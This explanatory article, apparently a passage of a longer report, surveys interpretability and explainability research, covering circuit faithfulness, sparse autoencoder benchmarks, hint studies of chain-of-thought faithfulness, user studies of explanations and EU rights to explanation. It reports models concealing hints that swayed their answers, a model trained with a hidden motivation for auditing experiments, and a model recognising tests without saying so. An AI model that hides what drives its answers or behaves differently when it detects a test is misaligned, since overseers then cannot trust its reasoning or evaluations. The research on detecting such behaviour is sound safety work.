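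Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single group of neurons. Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", which is the answer to the first step. Yavuz tested similar questions on three smaller models. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the film's main character is. This made the model favour the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

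Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between higher and lower confidence after looking at some of the results. Such a result shows that these neurons can change the answer, but not that they are the only ones that can. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this step from claiming "a circuit" to claiming "the circuit" among the common overstatements in the field.

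Circuits can also be too general or too specific to explain a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole layers and attention components with circuits made of single neurons. The circuits of larger components were much the same across inputs, but also across unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task.

### Can the score pick the better circuit?

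When a search finds several circuits, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. To calculate this score, they replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, and measure how close the output stays to the original. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that these replacements give the circuit inputs unlike those it normally receives. One circuit could score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

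They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, when the replacement signals came from other prompts. In one task, the model completes a year so that it comes after an earlier one. Among circuits that the team had made for this task by altering a published one, using zeros as replacements instead raised the share of wrong rankings from 4.4% to 53.4%. The team then restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs with persistent errors, and the ranking became correct in 96 of them.

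Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly either. But it is hard to trust a score that so often favours the circuit with more wrong answers. Makou and colleagues found another weakness in many studies, which keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

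### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover the features a network uses, but nobody has a list of a real network's features to check them against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from a list of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would care most about the features the autoencoders missed.

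The team also trained autoencoders on a real language model while forcing some of their weights to stay random or close to random. These did almost as well on the usual tests as autoencoders with no such restriction:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
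| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

So a good result on these tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering Google's Gemma 2 models towards them. The best detection method subtracted the average activation over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it. Its AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.914 for counting words and 0.695 for the autoencoders.

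Much of the gap came from the autoencoders' automatic labels. When the team used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, the autoencoders' score rose to 0.917. Choosing features this way didn't help with steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the autoencoders scored 0.165, while asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their study a partial rebuttal. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in online forums, and set a separate steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute, but still worse than prompting. On another benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a method trained on labelled examples was the best at locating the quantities a task depends on, and autoencoder features were no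 better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark has given researchers a common target, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants improved circuit searches by combining several methods and removing parts whose effect was unstable.

AxBench measures whether a method can find or produce concepts that people have named. A model might not use those concepts at all, so a high score isn't evidence of faithfulness, and a low one doesn't rule it out.

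### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can test written reasoning with a simpler experiment that needs no access to the network's internals. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model changes its answer to D, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

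In 2023 Turpin and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers by either suggesting an answer in the question or giving worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Suggested answers lowered accuracy the most, by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' reasoning gave other arguments for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the suggestion or the pattern.

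Two studies from 2025 repeated the experiment with models trained to reason at length before they answer. They are *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* by Chua and Evans, and Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues. The table shows how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

| Model | Study | Hint acknowledged |
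|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (not trained to reason at length) | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |

R1's two rates probably differ so much because the studies used different hints. Some of the Anthropic hints were presented as information that the model wasn't supposed to have. *Lie to Me* (2026), a newer hint study, cites evidence that faithfulness isn't a fixed property of a model and depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning. The rate also depends on whether researchers check the model's reasoning or its final answer, since a model can mention a hint only in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open-weight models. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may have quite different rates.

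Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. It measured how often a model gave the same answer to both and defended each answer with different arguments. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it in 0.04%.

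In an older test, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' written reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

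*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added to the text, the model could have ignored the text, or it could have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disputed the conclusion people drew from the hint experiments. A model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint such as "the answer is D". METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested hints that required complicated reasoning, and the models' text nearly always showed that they had used the hint. This fits the theory that a model has to write down intermediate results when a task needs more steps than it can do in one pass. The result becomes less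 reassuring as models learn to do more without writing. It also doesn't apply to a bias that needs only a single step, such as a preference for applicants from one neighbourhood.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one case, Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's description of its method with a trace of its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and drew an attribution graph. One group of features estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two gave 95.

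They then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is probably because Haiku learned to add by predicting sums, but learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. That training did not require the explanation to match the calculation.

The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a process that it doesn't show. Haiku also described its method after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, those digits would have become part of its input, and it could have used them to reach 95. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations that a model gives after it answers, but much weaker evidence against trusting reasoning that it writes beforehand.

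### What each kind of explanation is good for

| Explanation | What people can rely on it for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | How the output responds to changes that someone has actually tried | The steps inside, and the effect of changes nobody tried |
| Circuit | That certain parts can change the output on the prompts tested | Whether other parts could do the same, and what happens on other prompts |
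| Written reasoning | Intermediate results that the model could not do without, and leads to investigate | Influences that the text does not mention |

Counterfactuals are the safest post-hoc method because anyone who can run the model can check them. If a bank says that an income of £45,000 would have changed its decision, running the model again with that income shows whether this is true. SHAP values are harder to check because they don't predict the result of any single change.

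The evidence for a circuit is best when researchers replace activations with those from a carefully chosen second prompt and correctly predict the new answer, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. It is weakest when they only show that zeroing some neurons harms the model's performance. Written reasoning is more informative when the model says it followed the professor's hint, because investigators can test that claim. A model that doesn't mention the hint may still have followed it.

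More experiments could settle many of the current disputes, such as whether different circuits for harder tasks are interchangeable, whether better labels can make sparse autoencoders competitive, and how often the newest models' explanations omit a hint that influenced the answer.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and nobody thinks one of them must be false. On this view, several circuits can all be good explanations if each lets people predict and control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position, treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions, which should come with an estimate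 of its uncertainty.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that science aims at truth and that researchers should prefer explanations with properties that reliably indicate it. Philosophers disagree about which translations from activations to algorithms should count as valid, a question that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open whether there is an objectively right explanation of a network's mechanism.

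Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why the definition matters. Carrying the 1 is a correct reason to believe that the answer is 95, and a teacher who wanted a justification would fully accept it. But an engineer trying to predict which sums Haiku was likely to get wrong would look for mistakes in the carrying, when errors were more likely to come from a bad estimate of the sum's size.

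## Does seeing the data and the steps help people?

An explanation can match a model's calculation exactly and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions with and without an explanation of how the model reached them. The results depend on whether the researchers measure people's understanding of the model, their trust in it, how many of its errors they catch or how good their decisions are. An explanation often improves one of these without improving the others.

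### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model predicted each price as a weighted sum of either two facts about the apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Both versions of the model gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people could see.

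In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions followed theirs, although they would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model.

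The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for the small number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the weights could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, yet they corrected the price less than those who saw no weights. The result was the same when 750 new participants did the task with prices scaled to a tenth of the original figures, closer to typical American prices.

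In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The clear two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model influenced people about equally. But people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment first and noticed it was odd.

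The last experiment tested this idea by showing some people a note that pointed out unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The weights had apparently distracted people from the apartment itself, a problem that better presentation can largely fix.

The participants in the first three experiments also received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to study the model. The results are weaker evidence about a bank analyst who uses the same points score for years, or about researchers who read a model to find its faults, like those who discovered the asthma rule.

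### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Many studies have found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to agree with the AI more often, and the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

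The team, which included LIME's co-inventor Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. It recruited 1,626 crowd workers and paid accurate ones more. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were favourable, and others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

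| Who judged the beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the words behind the AI's answer | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanation did not measurably improve their performance. The same was true in the other two tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For beer reviews and law questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If an explanation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 84% of reviews that the AI gets right and lowered it by 10 points on the other 16%, the overall gain would be 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points. That is too small to notice, even though people would have become much worse at catching the AI's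 errors.

The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Workers then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have doubted the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

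### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

More recent experiments find the same gap between how people feel about a system and how well they use it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and plain language as ways to explain Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. All three increased trust. With rules, the average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9.

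*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested interfaces for explaining an AI's advice, including an assistant that people could ask questions. The interfaces increased understanding and trust, but people also relied on the AI too much. People who better understood which inputs mattered made better decisions with the AI. Greater trust did not improve decisions, because people who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its good and its bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

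*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another study in which explanations of single predictions did no better than confidence scores. It also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers measure success. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, selected 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. A higher trust score is an improvement only if the system deserves the trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 23 studies that measured how well people did a task with the system's help, but only two that measured reliance, meaning people's willingness to hand control to the system.

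People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its explanations by customer preference could therefore pick the ones that make its errors hardest to notice.

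### Showing users the inside of a chatbot

These experiments explained predictions, but *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study from MIT, showed ordinary users information from inside the network. The researchers asked 80 Americans to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular diagram of the traits their instructions would probably produce, such as empathy, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

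To build the diagram, the team had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to show its opposite. Subtracting the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first gives a direction b for the trait. If a is the list of activations at the end of the user's instructions, the score is

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

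where ‖b‖ is the length of b. With a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), for example, the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. The program then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn calls the diagram "something like a brain scan for AI" and hopes people will use it to prevent problems while still designing a chatbot. Participants seemed to need it, because before seeing any scores they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

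The diagram made little difference to what people did next:

| Average result | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Satisfaction with its character, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Different versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant, and it barely reached significance. The two groups ended up with similar chatbots and were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Even so, users rated the diagram 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

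More trust may not be a benefit here, since the chatbots scored lower on honesty than people expected. One participant noticed that the diagram gave honesty a low priority, and the chatbot then made false statements. But participants had only ten minutes to chat and revise, and designing a supportive chatbot may have been too easy for the warnings to matter. In the team's tests, the scores also tracked requested levels of empathy closely but were much less reliable for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Participants may therefore have misjudged some traits less than the comparison suggests.

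### Professionals and auditors

Even experts can be misled by a persuasive explanation. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when considering them for use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4 gave written reasons for its recommendations. Detailed, fluent reasons encouraged people to defer to GPT-4 even when it was wrong.

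The paper recommends making users check advice before they can accept it, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. The third apartment experiment offers some support for this, because people who had already made their own estimates coped better with the model's mistakes.

Auditors search a model for faults rather than deciding whether to accept one answer, and they can experiment on it. Researchers test whether access to the internals helps by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that made it behave oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors were AI agents, and some of them could use natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences.

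According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, agents with this tool identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Access to the internals made success at least four times as likely, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result doesn't show how well human specialists would do with the same sentences.

A single planted motivation may be unusually easy or hard to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since introduced AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing methods on many faults. These faults are also planted, and those that arise by accident in ordinary training may look different.

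According to Noqta, the tool used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model recognized a test without mentioning it in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%.

### What a refused customer can demand

A person subject to a decision usually can't run experiments on the model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract needed years just to get an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring firm to explain its assessment, and the firm appealed, citing trade secrecy. In 2019 a court ruled that the firm had broken data protection law. The customer then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the firm had done enough, even though she had learned nothing new from it.

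She took the city to court, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to supply scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check, because the information the firm had sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

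The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. For fully automated decisions with significant effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The right's main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons.

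The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step. A firm can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. If there were two different assessments, the firm must also explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

The judges accepted that a counterfactual might be enough, so a firm could satisfy a court without revealing the steps inside its model. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to the calculation.

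A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An authority or court that receives the information can check the firm's explanation against the model, if it has the necessary skills. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the Vienna court still has to decide the dispute itself.

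### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. They can ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system what part the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a human made using the system's output.

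Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amending law postponed, so it appears to have applied since then. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems in areas such as employment, education and credit do not apply until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to make much use of the right before then.

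Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so customers like the Austrian one should eventually be able to use Article 86. But the list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, points out. A customer flagged by the bank's fraud check could therefore rely only on the GDPR, and only if the decision was fully automated.

### Who can make use of what they see

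Rights like these assume that someone can understand the explanation and act on it. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) build on Ananny and Crawford's argument that transparency depends on the people around an algorithm and how they use it, so it can't be a property of the algorithm alone. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience with expertise, time and a willingness to ask awkward questions.

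Their main example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people questioned the results less once the model was open. People apparently took openness as a sign of quality, much as participants in the experiments did with explanations.

Experts may not be critical enough either. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, because it used a similar model, but this also made it unlikely to question the approach. Even Pensim2's developers didn't fully understand it. One knew how the spreadsheets applied certain parameters but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. A model's owner may also replace it before outsiders have finished working through it.

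These are conventional models, and the claim about the 2050 Calculator is based on its developers' impressions. But merely publishing a network with billions of learned parameters is unlikely to attract a larger or better-informed audience.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for giving different information to the people affected, the public and competitors, since each group would use it differently. They see organizations that make decisions as agents of the public that may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. Regulators should therefore check any claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or enable gaming before accepting it.

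Cofone and Strandburg propose that organizations first disclose how often a system makes each kind of error and how errors and outcomes are distributed across groups. People can use these figures without understanding the model, and the figures are little help to anyone trying to copy or game it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 20% from another. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the lender must disclose more unless it could justify the difference. A lender can't calculate these rates from its records alone, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Amazon tested a program for screening job applicants and found that it disadvantaged women, which no applicant could have discovered from a single rejection.

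A few capable readers can also protect people who never look at the data. One researcher's check of LAION-5B led to the withdrawal of the dataset, which contained abuse images, and a group in Dublin grades the European summaries of training data, which most people will never open. Kemper and Kolkman would probably agree, since they want effort to go into finding and keeping such readers.
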